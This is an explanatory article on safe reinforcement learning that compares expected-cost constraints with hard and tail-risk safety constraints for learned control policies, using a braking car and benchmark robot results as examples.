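# Expected-cost constraints and hard safety guarantees for learned policies

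## Policies, costs and two ways to state a safety requirement

Safe reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains systems to do a task well while avoiding harm. The system might steer a car, fly a drone or route network traffic. In each case a program picks one action after another, and every action changes the situation. Some situations are bad enough that the people responsible want them to happen rarely or never.

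A requirement that failures be rare leads to different mathematics than a requirement that they never happen. To make failures rare, engineers usually limit the average amount of harm and train the system to stay within that limit, which still allows an occasional failure. To rule failures out, they usually add a safety filter, which checks each action the system proposes and changes it if it could lead to failure.

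### The vocabulary, with a car and a wall

A car is driving straight at a wall at v metres per second, with its front bumper d metres from the wall. Its maximum braking is a = 5 m/s², so each second of full braking reduces its speed by 5 metres per second. In the simplest version of the example, the wall stands still, the sensors measure d and v exactly, and the brakes respond at once.

The pair (d, v) is the car's *state*, the information that, together with the next action, determines what can happen next. The *action* is how hard to brake or accelerate. A *policy*, written π, is the rule that maps what the car observes to an action. In modern work it is usually a trained neural network that takes the two numbers as input and outputs a braking command. Many policies involve chance. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues, 2025) defines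 a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities over actions, so the same gap and speed might produce hard braking nine times in ten and light braking the tenth time. The environment can involve chance too. On ice, the same braking command from the same state might lead to several next states, each with its own probability.

A *trajectory*, or episode, is one run of the policy from a starting state to the end of the task. For the car, it is a single approach that ends when the car stops or hits the wall. *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (2023) represents a trajectory as a list of the state, action, reward, cost and next state at each step. The *reward* is a number that measures progress on the task; here it might be larger the sooner the car stops near the wall. The *cost* is a non-negative number for something unwanted. The simplest choice is 1 at the step where the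 car touches the wall and 0 at every other step. The *failure set* F contains the states that must never occur, which here are all those with no gap left between the car and the wall.

Training needs a single score for a whole trajectory, so the algorithm adds the rewards up, usually with a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1. A reward t steps away counts γᵗ times its face value. With γ = 0.99, something that happens 100 steps from now counts for about 0.37 of what it would count for immediately. The discounted sum of rewards is the *return*, and the discounted sum of costs is the cost return. Some researchers drop the discount and add up the raw costs over an episode of fixed length. (In formulas about cost, the letter d means a budget and not the gap, as in much of the literature, and aₜ, with a time index, means the action at step t.)

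### How training changes a policy

OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), which announced a set of test environments for this field, describes reinforcement learning as a process in which agents try things, see what happens, and become more likely to repeat what went well. In common policy-gradient methods, the current policy produces a batch of trajectories. For each action, the algorithm estimates the *advantage*, which is how much better the outcome was than the policy's usual outcome from that state. It then adjusts the network's weights slightly to make actions with a positive advantage more probable and actions with a negative advantage less probable. The updated policy produces the next batch.

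In a typical experiment, reported in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Ray, Achiam and Amodei trained simulated robots to reach goals among obstacles. Each episode lasted 1,000 steps. For the two simpler robots, each batch held 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes, so a run of ten million steps allowed a little over 330 rounds of learning. In each round, the algorithm therefore estimates average reward and cost from a few dozen trajectories. The update only makes an action more or less likely in states of a certain kind, and the basic loop does not check individual actions before the robot carries them out.

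### Constrained Markov decision processes

Subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever something bad happens is a poor way to state a safety requirement, though it is the obvious way to make such a learner careful. Bista (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a collision with a penalty of 100. The agent may still choose the collision if it expects more reward elsewhere, or if the penalty has the wrong scale. Ray and colleagues object more generally that a designer cannot work out, before running the training, which penalty will produce the desired level of safety. A penalty that is too small gives unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large can leave an agent that learns nothing. They also point out that safety requirements tend to have a saturation point, past which further reductions bring no useful gain; a budget specifies that point directly.

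A *constrained Markov decision process*, or CMDP, keeps reward and cost apart. A plain Markov decision process is the standard model of the setting described so far: states, actions, a reward, a discount factor, and transition probabilities that depend only on the current state and action. The constrained version adds a cost and a budget d. The problem is then to find the policy π that

maximises J(π) = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

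subject to C(π) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d.

E is the expected value, the average over all the trajectories that π could produce, weighted by their probability. It accounts for randomness in the starting state, the policy's choices and the environment's response. The inequality is the *expected-cost constraint*, and a policy that meets it is *feasible*. A problem can have several costs, each with its own budget. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration*, a policy counts as safe if its expected cost return is below the threshold, and "safe policy" may mean no more than that in other papers too.

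The usual reference for the model is Eitan Altman's 1999 monograph, but work on it goes back further. *Asymptotic properties of constrained Markov decision processes* (1993) treated both discounted and average costs. Communication networks were an important application. Altman's *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* describes networks that carry voice, video and data together, where each kind of traffic needs its own bounds on delay and loss. An operator can reasonably maximise throughput while keeping average delay under a limit, because one late packet seldom does serious harm.

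Altman also showed what form an optimal policy can take in models with finitely many states. According to Kushwaha and colleagues, some optimal policy depends only on the current state, though it may have to choose between actions at random to meet the budget exactly. Linear programming finds such a policy when the model is known and of moderate size. Neither condition holds for most robots, so their designers use methods that learn from samples instead.

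A budget over the whole trajectory suits quantities that accumulate. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2022) give total energy consumption and over-use of resources as examples in *Evaluating Model-free Reinforcement Learning toward Safety-critical Tasks*. Brake-pad wear is similar, since a light day can make up for a heavy one. Zhang and colleagues consider a constraint at every step indispensable for avoiding accidents and damage.

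### The hard constraint

A *hard constraint* requires that no trajectory ever enters the failure set. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways of writing a safety constraint. One of them puts an upper bound on the probability that a trajectory visits an unsafe state at any step, and setting that bound to zero gives the hard constraint.

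| | Expected-cost constraint | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …] ≤ d | P(sₜ ∈ F for some t) = 0 |
| In words | The cost return, averaged over trajectories, is at most d | The probability of ever entering the failure set is zero |
| For the car | Contacts with the wall, averaged over many approaches, stay within the budget | The gap stays above zero at every moment of every approach |
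| Typical use | Energy, delay, wear | Collisions, torque limits, pressure limits |

Here sₜ is the state at step t and P is a probability over the trajectories that the policy produces. Kushwaha and colleagues give examples of quantities for which exceeding a limit once is enough to cause damage: the torque on a robot's joint, the altitude of a drone in a restricted corridor, and the pressure in a chemical plant. Their driving example is a minimum distance that the vehicle must keep at every time step.

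In theory, the two requirements are the same when the budget d is zero. Suppose the cost is 1 in the failure set and 0 elsewhere. Because costs are never negative, the average is zero only if trajectories with a collision have probability zero. In practice, trying to get a hard constraint by setting d = 0 and training as usual tends to work poorly. According to Zhang and colleagues, an agent with a budget close to zero often either fails to improve or still ends up with a cost above zero, partly because a constraint over thousands of steps is so easy to break and it is hard to tell which actions caused the violation.

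### The Lagrangian method

The most common way to train for an expected-cost constraint is the Lagrangian method, which penalises cost and adjusts the penalty during training. The learner maximises J(π) − λ(C(π) − d), where d is the cost budget and the multiplier λ ≥ 0 is the penalty per unit of cost. For a given λ, this amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The algorithm uses the measured cost to update λ to λ + η(C(π) − d), or to zero if that number is negative, where η is a small step size. The penalty therefore rises while the policy is over budget and can fall once it is under. OpenAI gives the example of a self-driving car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, and the fine goes up until the car meets it. In Bista's example of a drone serving a communication network, λ is 4 and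 one move has a reward advantage of 5.2 and a cost advantage of 1.4, meaning 1.4 more cost than usual from that state. The move scores 5.2 − 4 × 1.4 = −0.4, so training makes it less likely. If λ were 3, the move would score +1.0 and training would make it more likely.

### When the requirement has to hold

Neither formula specifies when the requirement applies. A method can meet it while the policy is learning, with the final policy, or in conditions unlike those of training, and success in one case is weak evidence of success in the others.

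An agent makes mistakes as it explores during training. The Lagrangian method gives limited protection against them because its multiplier, which sets the penalty on costs, changes only after the costs have occurred. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020), in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, trace violations during training to a multiplier that overshoots and oscillates. The standard update responds to the accumulated excess over the cost limit; their version also responds to the excess's current size and rate of change, which damps the oscillations. *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control* (2019) advises that the Lagrangian method may be unsuitable where safety during training is crucial. The problem was still current in 2026, when *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) described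 a cycle of too little penalty followed by too much, with violations in one phase and excessive caution in the other. Better tuning also has limits because, as Ray and colleagues note, a standard learner with neither a model of its environment nor a store of past experience must keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them.

Constraint violations during training may be harmless if a policy learns entirely in simulation, where only the finished policy's behavior matters. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) distinguish methods that satisfy constraints during training from those that satisfy them only afterward. Some methods add a safety layer to the network, and an agent using this approach has learned a task without any violations. Others violate the constraints during training but produce a policy that satisfies them.

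Ray and colleagues measure the safety of the final policy separately from safety during training. In their tests, each unsafe step costs 1 and the budget is 25 per episode, so a policy that exactly meets the budget takes an average of 25 unsafe steps per 1,000-step episode. They compare the final policy's average cost with that budget. For training, they report the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps. They concede that a run whose costs vary widely can have the same cost rate as a steady one.

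Neither figure covers conditions that the training left out. The expected value in a CMDP is an average over particular starting states and transition probabilities. If the road is more slippery than any in training, C(π) has a different value, which nobody has measured. Ray and colleagues rearrange the obstacles at random before each episode so that a robot cannot succeed by memorising a route, but they do not set aside separate layouts for testing. They leave for later work the case of an agent that moves to a new task under the same safety requirements and may become less cautious as it learns. Bista lists good safety in simulation but poor safety in deployment as a common failure, and gives missing disturbances or model uncertainty as the likely cause.

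A hard constraint depends on its assumptions in the same way. The probability of a violation is zero under a particular model of how the car moves, and a proof that assumes 5 m/s² of braking does not cover a car whose brakes deliver less.

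## Why a policy that meets its cost budget can still fail

A car whose policy meets its cost budget can still crash into a wall, even if the brakes, sensors and road exactly match the training conditions. Some of the reasons follow from the constraint itself, so perfect training would not remove them. Others arise because training has to estimate an average cost from a limited number of trajectories.

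### What an average leaves open

A policy with a cost of 0 in 95% of its trajectories and 500 in the other 5% has an average cost of 0.05 × 500 = 25, so it meets a budget of 25. So does a policy with a cost of 25 in every trajectory. The Lagrangian method treats the two alike because, as Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, its multiplier responds only to the difference between the average cost and the budget.

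The average does put some limit on bad trajectories. Markov's inequality holds for any cost C that is never negative, and any positive number k:

P(C ≥ k) ≤ E[C] / k.

A budget of 25 allows at most 25% of trajectories to cost 100 or more, and at most 5% to cost 500 or more, because any larger share would by itself push the average above 25. The example above exactly reaches the second limit, so the average alone cannot give a tighter one. For k = 1 the inequality is useless, since it bounds the probability by 25 and no probability exceeds 1. If each unsafe step costs 1, a policy can meet the budget and still have an unsafe step in every episode.

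If a catastrophe that ends the trajectory has a cost of 1, everything else has a cost of 0, and there is no discount, the average cost equals the probability of the catastrophe. The budget is then a permitted failure probability. A budget of 0.001 allows the car to hit the wall on one approach in a thousand, or 1,000 times in a million approaches. A test car making 200 approaches would probably not crash, because its chance of at least one crash is only about 18%.

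When a cost can recur, its average is a poor substitute for the probability of failure. *Safe Policies for Reinforcement Learning via Primal-Dual Methods* (2019) starts with a limit on the probability of leaving a safe set, then replaces it with a constraint on an average over time steps, which ordinary learning algorithms can handle. Meeting the new constraint is necessary for meeting the original limit, but not sufficient. A car that spends 99.9% of its steps in safe states might still leave them once in every 1,000-step drive. The paper adds a safety margin to the average constraint to compensate.

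### Failures that come late

Discounting weakens the constraint further. With a discount factor of 0.99, a failure that is certain to happen at step 500 adds only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.007, to the cost return. If the car chooses ten actions a second, a budget of 0.01 would therefore allow a policy that crashes 50 seconds or more into every drive.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021) proves that, if entering an unsafe state has a cost of 1, a discounted budget is the same as a limit on the probability of failure over a trajectory that has probability 1 − γ of ending after each step. At γ = 0.99, the trajectory lasts about 100 steps on average and has a 0.7% chance of reaching step 500. This may describe a task that could stop at any moment, but not a car that always drives for 1,000 steps.

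A discount factor closer to 1 gives late failures more weight. The failure at step 500 counts for about 0.08 with a factor of 0.995 and about 0.6 with a factor of 0.999. Experimenters often train with one measure and report another. In the software that Tetteh and Fleming tested, training uses discounted value estimates, while evaluation adds up undiscounted costs over the whole episode.

### How training uses up the budget

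In the car example, stopping sooner near the wall earns more reward, so a policy can gain by keeping its speed up for longer and braking later. If the budget allows a few more crashes, the best policy under the constraint brakes later. The Lagrangian method also encourages this risk. While the measured cost is below budget, the multiplier falls, riskier actions score better, and the cost rises until it reaches the budget or the multiplier reaches zero. Stooke and colleagues accordingly treat the cost limit as a setpoint, the value a controller tries to hold.

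In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained simulated robots with an algorithm of the same name (CPO), which drove the cost almost directly to the limit in every task. Without a constraint, training the same robots for reward pushed the cost above the limit.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (Castellano, Min and colleagues, 2021) describes a problem, small enough to solve by hand, in which an agent has two actions. Going left earns reward, causes one unit of damage and leaves the agent where it was; going right ends the episode. If the agent can use only its current state, the best policy under an average damage budget c goes left with probability c/(1 + c) at every step, so average damage equals the budget. For c = 25 that probability is 25/26, and damage varies widely between episodes. About 4% of episodes have no damage, 36% have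 more than 25 units and 2% have more than 100. An agent that counted its damage and went right after 25 units would earn the same average reward with no variation in damage, but a constraint on average damage does not favor that policy.

In *SB-TRPO*, Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025) tested how raising the cost budget affects the share of episodes with no violations. They trained robots on tasks from *Safety-Gymnasium* (2023), a benchmark that extends OpenAI's Safety Gym. In Car Circle, a wheeled robot earns reward for circling quickly and incurs a cost when it leaves a marked zone. Raising CPO's budget from 0 to 15 cut the share of violation-free episodes from 99% to 54%. In Swimmer Velocity, where the robot has a speed limit, the share fell from 99% to 0.1%.

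Accepting more risk did increase reward in Car Circle. With a budget of 0, CPO's robot mostly shuffled back and forth near the centre. Raising the budget to 15 increased its average reward from about 1 to 8, even with every unsafe episode counted as zero. However, a larger budget does not always reduce safety. On Point Goal, a harder navigation task, 79% of a Lagrangian method's episodes were free of violations with a budget of 0 and 82% with a budget of 15, a difference well within the variation between training runs.

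### Failures too rare to see

A policy learns to avoid crashes from trajectories that contain crashes or near misses. In experiments by Ray and colleagues, the simpler robots learned from batches of 30 episodes. If a policy crashed once in 1,000 approaches, with one approach per episode, 97% of such batches would contain no crash, and a full run of 10,000 episodes would contain about ten. In most rounds the measured cost would be zero, and the policy would have no crash to learn from.

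Wagner and colleagues attribute part of the remaining safety problem on their harder tasks to sparse costs and noisy estimates from small samples. In those tasks, a robot incurs a cost when it touches a hazard but gets little information from almost touching one. To add the missing signal, Achiam and colleagues trained a second network to predict the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, up to 20 in the harder tasks, and added that prediction to the cost. This generally brought the true cost closer to its limit, but the predictor's training data must include enough failures.

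Testing the finished policy runs into the same shortage. If a policy fails with probability p, the chance of seeing no failure in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when p is about 3/n. A clean record of n runs therefore rules out, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 3/n. For a hundred clean runs, that limit is about 3%. Showing that a policy fails at most once in 1,000 runs takes about 3,000 clean runs, and showing that it fails at most once in a million takes about 3 million. A real car making one approach a minute, day and night, would need almost six years to complete 3 million runs.

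### What CPO guarantees

So far the policy has met its budget. Training may also miss it, and the guarantees on offer are weaker than they sound.

An algorithm has to choose the next policy using data from the current one, but the new policy will visit different states, where its cost may be higher than those data suggest. CPO handles this by limiting the size of each change. It uses the current policy's trajectories to estimate how a small change would affect reward and cost. It then picks the change with the highest predicted reward that keeps the predicted cost within the budget d and the new action probabilities close to the old ones. It measures closeness by the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and keeps it at or below a step size δ.

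Achiam and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the cost of the new policy (their Proposition 2):

C(π_new) ≤ d + √(2δ) · γ · ε / (1 − γ)².

Here ε is the largest expected cost advantage, in absolute value, that the new policy's actions have in any state. It measures how much the cost from that state could change if the policy changed its actions there. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) adds up the change over the trajectory. The other accounts for the new policy reaching states that the old one seldom visited.

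With a step size of 0.01 and a discount of 0.99, which Wagner and colleagues list as CPO's settings in a standard software library, and with ε = 1, the permitted excess is

√0.02 × 0.99 × 1 / 0.01² ≈ 1,400.

If each step costs at most 1, the largest possible discounted cost is 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100. The bound is true, but even a policy that is unsafe at every step satisfies it. Achiam and colleagues used a discount of 0.995 in their runs. With the same step size and ε, the bound then allows an excess of about 5,600, while the maximum cost is 200. Lowering the allowed excess to 1 at a discount of 0.99 would require a step size about two million times smaller, and training would make almost no progress.

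CPO does much better in experiments than its bound guarantees. In the original tests, it roughly enforced the cost limit in every task. But those results cover only those tasks, and the algorithm used in practice differs from the one in the proof. *First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) lists three sources of error: the algorithm estimates costs from samples, replaces the true functions with simple local approximations, and solves a large system of equations only approximately. When a bad step takes the policy over budget, CPO makes recovery updates that aim only to reduce cost, but the same paper reports that these may not always work well.

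A more recent guarantee can require a lot of data to give a tight bound. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) bounds the violation throughout training by the bias of the estimates plus an error that shrinks as the number of trajectories grows. The method can also limit the probability of a collision directly. Under the paper's formula, keeping the sampling error in that probability to one percentage point, with 95% confidence over 330 updates, takes at least 200,000 trajectories per update. Reducing the error to a tenth of that takes at least 20 million. A second term in the formula grows with the number of weights in the network and can make the required number far larger.

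The designer can tighten the constraint in advance to absorb the remaining error. Mestres and colleagues deployed policies trained this way on a humanoid robot and a small drone, though they acknowledge that the practical version did not meet all the theory's assumptions. Even where the theorem applies, it guarantees only an average or a probability, not the outcome of a particular flight.

### Why the multiplier oscillates

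The Lagrangian method also adjusts its penalty too late. The multiplier, which sets the weight of the penalty, rises for as long as the cost is over budget. With a budget of 25, it is still rising when the cost has fallen from 60 to 30, and it peaks only when the cost reaches 25. The cost then keeps falling and the multiplier falls too, so the penalty is light again by the time the policy returns to risky behaviour.

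Engineers call a rule that responds to accumulated error *integral control*. Stooke and colleagues recognised its effect in a simulated four-legged robot, where cost and multiplier oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart throughout training. The average cost over the whole run might look acceptable, but the designer deploys a single policy, which is over budget if it was saved near a peak in cost.

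A multiplier that changes slowly can allow many rounds of violations before the penalty takes full effect, as Stooke and colleagues note. Yet proofs that the Lagrangian method converges usually assume that the multiplier changes more slowly than the policy. In one of Achiam and colleagues' comparisons, a simulated ant stayed roughly within its limit until about round 350, then learned to run, and its cost jumped before the multiplier could adjust. In a simpler task, starting with a very large multiplier prevented violations but greatly reduced the reward. CPO avoids the lag in the multiplier by calculating a new one at every update.

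In some problems, no fixed multiplier, and so no fixed weighting of the objectives, produces the best policy. *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Its solution is to make the multiplier an input to the policy, so that the policy's behaviour can change as the multiplier changes.

Researchers have proposed many fixes for the oscillation. The version by Stooke and colleagues damps it but adds new settings. According to *Safety-Gymnasium*, the multiplier oscillates again if it responds too strongly to the current cost and adjusts slowly if it responds too weakly. Another approach adds a penalty on the square of the violation. *CSPO* (2026) reports that this can also make the multiplier grow rapidly and oscillate, because one setting controls both the size of the correction and how fast the multiplier changes.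 *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates disturbances in the cost and compensates for them. This reduced oscillation in simulation, and the paper leaves tests on real robots for later work.

### An average over the training conditions

Because the expected cost is an average over the training conditions, it depends on how often each situation came up.

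Suppose 1% of training approaches take place on ice. The policy crashes once in 10,000 approaches on a dry road and once in 20 on ice. Its overall crash rate is 0.99 × 0.0001 + 0.01 × 0.05, or about 0.0006, which meets a budget of 0.001. In a month when 40% of approaches are icy, the same policy crashes in about 2% of all approaches, twenty times the budget. Only the share of icy approaches has changed. The policy met the budget in training because the constraint applied to the average crash rate, which let many dry approaches outweigh a few dangerous ones.

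### Measuring the worst tenth of episodes

Researchers usually report a policy's average cost, which doesn't show how common the lopsided distributions in these examples are. Tetteh and Fleming tried to measure this directly in a study from October 2026. They ran each trained policy for 100 fresh episodes of up to 1,000 steps, with a budget of 25, and compared the average cost with the average over the ten highest-cost episodes, which is the *conditional value at risk* (CVaR) at 10%. They call a policy tail-safe if its CVaR is also at most 25.

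The tasks came from Safety-Gymnasium. In the navigation tasks, a simple robot had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards. In the locomotion tasks, a simulated legged robot had to move without exceeding a speed limit, and each step over the limit had a cost of 1.

The first test covered five standard algorithms on three navigation tasks. In the nine combinations the study reports, the worst tenth of episodes had average costs between 4.4 and 18.2 times the budget. Most of these policies also exceeded the budget on average. On PointGoal1, three algorithms earned high returns of about 25, but their average costs were around 50, twice the budget. Only CPO met the budget on average, with a cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139.

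The clearest example came from a later test of SAC-Lagrangian on PointPush1. This algorithm combines the Lagrangian method with soft actor-critic, a common learning algorithm that reuses past experience. Its average cost per episode was 8, less than a third of the budget, but the worst tenth of episodes averaged 76, three times the budget. That is 9.5 times the overall average, so the worst tenth of episodes accounted for about 95% of the total cost.

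| Task | Method | Return | Average cost | Worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| PointGoal1 | CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PointPush1 | SAC-Lagrangian | 0.0 | 8 | 76 |
| PointPush1 | OQ-SAC | −0.1 | 20 | 204 |
| HalfCheetah | SAC-Lagrangian | 3,255 | 308 | 597 |
| HalfCheetah | OQ-SAC | 2,868 | 0 | 0 |
| Ant | SAC-Lagrangian | 2,909 | 2.9 | 6.1 |

The three policies in the table that met the average budget but failed in the tail also earned almost no return. Some of their episodes went badly wrong even though the policies were barely doing the task.

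Tetteh and Fleming then tried stricter training, using four families of methods in 38 runs on two navigation tasks. Some of the methods penalised the tail of the cost distribution directly. As the penalties grew, return fell towards zero, but on PointGoal1 the cost in the worst tenth of episodes stayed above about 130.

Their own method, OQ-SAC, adapts an earlier algorithm. An ordinary cost estimator predicts the average future cost for each state and action. Each of OQ-SAC's estimators instead predicts 16 points across the range of possible future costs, and the policy's penalty is based on the four highest. During data collection, the method also shifts actions towards those that could plausibly have high reward and low cost, so that an overly cautious policy does not miss them. The multiplier is fixed at a value chosen for each task.

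OQ-SAC was tail-safe in every training run on three of the four locomotion tasks. On the fourth, Walker2d, four of five runs passed and the other narrowly missed, at 28.3. OQ-SAC and the two standard methods tested beside it failed on all four navigation tasks. The new components do not seem to explain the successes, because policies on two locomotion tasks remained tail-safe when Tetteh and Fleming removed either the tail penalty or the exploratory nudge.

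These results suggest that the task matters more than the algorithm. A method could control the tail of the cost distribution when the robot had a reliable way to stay safe and still earn high returns. On HalfCheetah, all of OQ-SAC's episodes stayed within budget and earned high returns. On PointButton1, only 7% of evaluation episodes were safe and earned high returns, possibly because the hazards lie where the robot needs to go, whereas the HalfCheetah robot can obey a speed limit and keep running.

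An experiment with different numbers of hazards on PointGoal1 partly fits this account. With one, four and eight hazards, return stayed near 27 while the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes rose from 41 to 82 and then 177. The two-hazard setting was an exception. Although 94% of its episodes were within budget, the worst tenth averaged 116 and return was slightly negative. Each setting had only one training run, so the trend is weak evidence. In the broader comparison, at least one method controlled the tail on every locomotion task and none did on any navigation task, but these two kinds of task differ in much more than the availability of safe routes. Most results also come from three training runs, with the tail figure for each based on ten episodes.

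### Where an average is enough

An expected-cost constraint is still appropriate for costs that simply accumulate. The average is what matters for these costs, so a stricter constraint would reduce performance without any benefit. Even Wagner and colleagues, whose own method aims for zero cost, consider an expected-cost constraint appropriate for wear and for resources such as battery charge. But the average must be taken over the right period. If a robot must finish each mission on one charge, charge left over from one mission cannot make up for running out during another.

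For more serious harm, a designer can choose a smaller budget. Since the worst tenth can average at most ten times the mean, a policy with a true average cost of 2.5 is certain to be tail-safe at 25. Tetteh and Fleming found that a smaller reduction is sometimes enough. They retrained SAC-Lagrangian with a target of 10 on HalfCheetah and 5 on Hopper, and both policies passed the tail test. The HalfCheetah policy's return was 1,693, well below OQ-SAC's 2,868. Each result comes from a single run.

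Wagner and colleagues reject this defence when any cost means catastrophe. They argue that no amount of catastrophic failure is meaningfully "acceptable", and that a positive budget turns the safety requirement into one more setting to tune. Their argument is persuasive against a budget of 25 collisions, which comes from a benchmark, but less so against a very small budget. People accept some risk of death whenever they drive, and a car maker could reasonably require fewer than one crash in ten million approaches. An expected-cost constraint can state that requirement exactly if it counts each crash once and does not discount it. The difficulty is showing that the policy meets it. Testing alone would take about 30 million approaches without a crash, on the roads and in the weather where people will use the car.

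## Constraints stricter than an average

Several requirements are stricter than a limit on average cost but weaker than a ban on all failures. Some allow a bad episode if it is rare, and others only if it is mild.

### One policy against seven requirements

Suppose a robot runs episodes of 1,000 steps. Each unsafe step has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. Let C be the total undiscounted cost of one episode. Under the robot's policy, C is 0 in 90% of episodes, 20 in 8% and 200 in 2%. The budget is 25.

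| Requirement | Formula | This policy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | E[C] ≤ 25 | 5.6 | Meets it |
| Chance constraint on the budget | P(C > 25) ≤ 5% | 2% | Meets it |
| Chance constraint on any unsafe step | P(C > 0) ≤ 5% | 10% | Fails |
| CVaR of the worst tenth | CVaR ≤ 25 | 56 | Fails |
| Budget for every trajectory | P(C ≤ 25) = 1 | 98% | Fails |
| Limit at every time step | P(cₜ ≤ 0.5) = 1 for every t | Unsafe steps cost 1 | Fails |
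| Zero cost with probability one | P(C = 0) = 1 | 90% | Fails |

Papers often write "almost surely" for "with probability one".

A *chance constraint* limits how often something happens but not how bad it is. If the worst 2% of episodes had a cost of 1,000 each, the policy would still meet the chance constraint on the budget. The version that counts any unsafe step is a *joint* chance constraint, because it covers all the steps of an episode together. Wachi and colleagues note that it is hard to solve directly. One workaround limits the expected number of unsafe steps, which is never smaller than the probability of at least one. A limit of 0.05 therefore keeps the failure probability at or below 5%, but it also excludes some policies that meet the chance constraint. For example, a policy that enters a hazard in 1% of episodes and stays there for 20 steps averages 0.2 unsafe steps per episode.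 This is four times the limit, although the policy fails only a fifth as often as the chance constraint permits.

Optimisers usually compute the CVaR of the worst fraction α of episodes as the smallest value, over all numbers ν, of

ν + E[max(C − ν, 0)] / α.

With α = 0.1, the minimum is 20 + 0.02 × 180 / 0.1 = 56, at ν = 20. The result depends heavily on α. With α = 0.25, the worst quarter of the same episodes averages 22.4, which is within the budget.

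If the designers made the 2% of very bad episodes harmless, no episode would cost more than 20. The policy would then meet the budget on every trajectory, and its CVaR would fall to 16. It would still fail the last two requirements in the table, because 8% of its episodes would contain unsafe steps.

A limit at every time step can change over time, as a speed limit does along a road. Wachi and colleagues also describe an "instantaneous" constraint that limits only the expected cost at each step, which is still an average over episodes. If the robot's unsafe steps fall evenly across the episode, the expected cost at each step is 0.0056. The policy would meet a limit of 0.01 at every step even though a tenth of its episodes contain unsafe steps.

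Zero cost with probability one implies every other requirement in the table. If every trajectory stays within a budget, the CVaR constraint with that budget also holds, since even the worst episodes are within it. The CVaR constraint implies the expected-cost constraint, because the average cost of the worst tenth of episodes is at least the average cost of all episodes. It also limits the share of episodes over budget to a tenth, because if the share were larger, every episode in the worst tenth would cost more than 25. None of these implications works in reverse.

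Expected-cost and chance constraints do not imply each other. Suppose the budget is 25 per episode and the chance constraint lets at most 5% of episodes exceed it. A policy that costs 1,000 in 4% of episodes and nothing otherwise meets the chance constraint, but its average cost is 40. A policy that costs 40 in 60% of episodes and nothing otherwise meets the expected-cost constraint with an average of 24, but it exceeds the budget in most episodes. Per-step limits and trajectory budgets also do not imply each other unless both are zero. With graded costs, a limit of 0.5 per step allows a total of 500 over 1,000 steps, while a total budget of 25 allows 25 steps that cost 1 each.

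### Why the policy needs a memory

A car driving between two cities must not run out of fuel on any trip, however little it uses on average. McMahan and Zhu (2023), in *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to illustrate a constraint that accumulated cost must stay within a budget at every point in the trajectory. If the car can refuel, some costs are negative, so a trip can end within budget after exceeding it on the way. If no costs are negative, checking the final total is enough.

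McMahan and Zhu prove that policies optimised for an expected-cost or chance constraint can exceed a hard budget by any amount. Training with a smaller budget to leave a margin can reduce reward by any amount. The policy needs to know how much of the budget it has used, because otherwise it must either always act cautiously or risk exceeding it.

In the two-action problem from Castellano and colleagues, going left earns reward but causes damage. If an agent that sees only its current state goes left with any positive probability, it will sometimes do so more often than the damage budget allows. Its only acceptable policy is therefore to end the episode immediately and earn nothing.

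Adding a running total of the cost to the state turns the problem into ordinary reinforcement learning, but it can make the set of states very large. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even with one state and two actions, because the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items under a weight limit) is a special case. With two budgets, even finding a policy that stays within both is NP-hard. McMahan and Zhu give efficient algorithms for the case where the policy may slightly exceed its budget and individual costs are not too large.

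### Sauté RL

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, apply the same idea to neural networks. The name stands for "safety augmented". Their method tracks the remaining budget z, starting at z₀ = d and updating it after each step:

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ.

Dividing by the discount factor γ keeps the remaining budget in the units of the current step. The experiments use γ = 1 for safety costs, so z is what remains of the budget. The network receives z and the usual observations, and can act more cautiously as z falls. Once z drops below zero, the method replaces the reward at every remaining step with a fixed penalty of size n. A wrapper around the environment makes these changes, so the learning algorithm stays the same.

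The "almost surely" in the paper's title comes from making the penalty infinite. A policy with any positive probability of exceeding the budget then has an infinitely bad expected score. If some policy has a finite score, the best policy must stay within the budget with probability one. The argument applies only if such a policy exists and the learner finds the best one.

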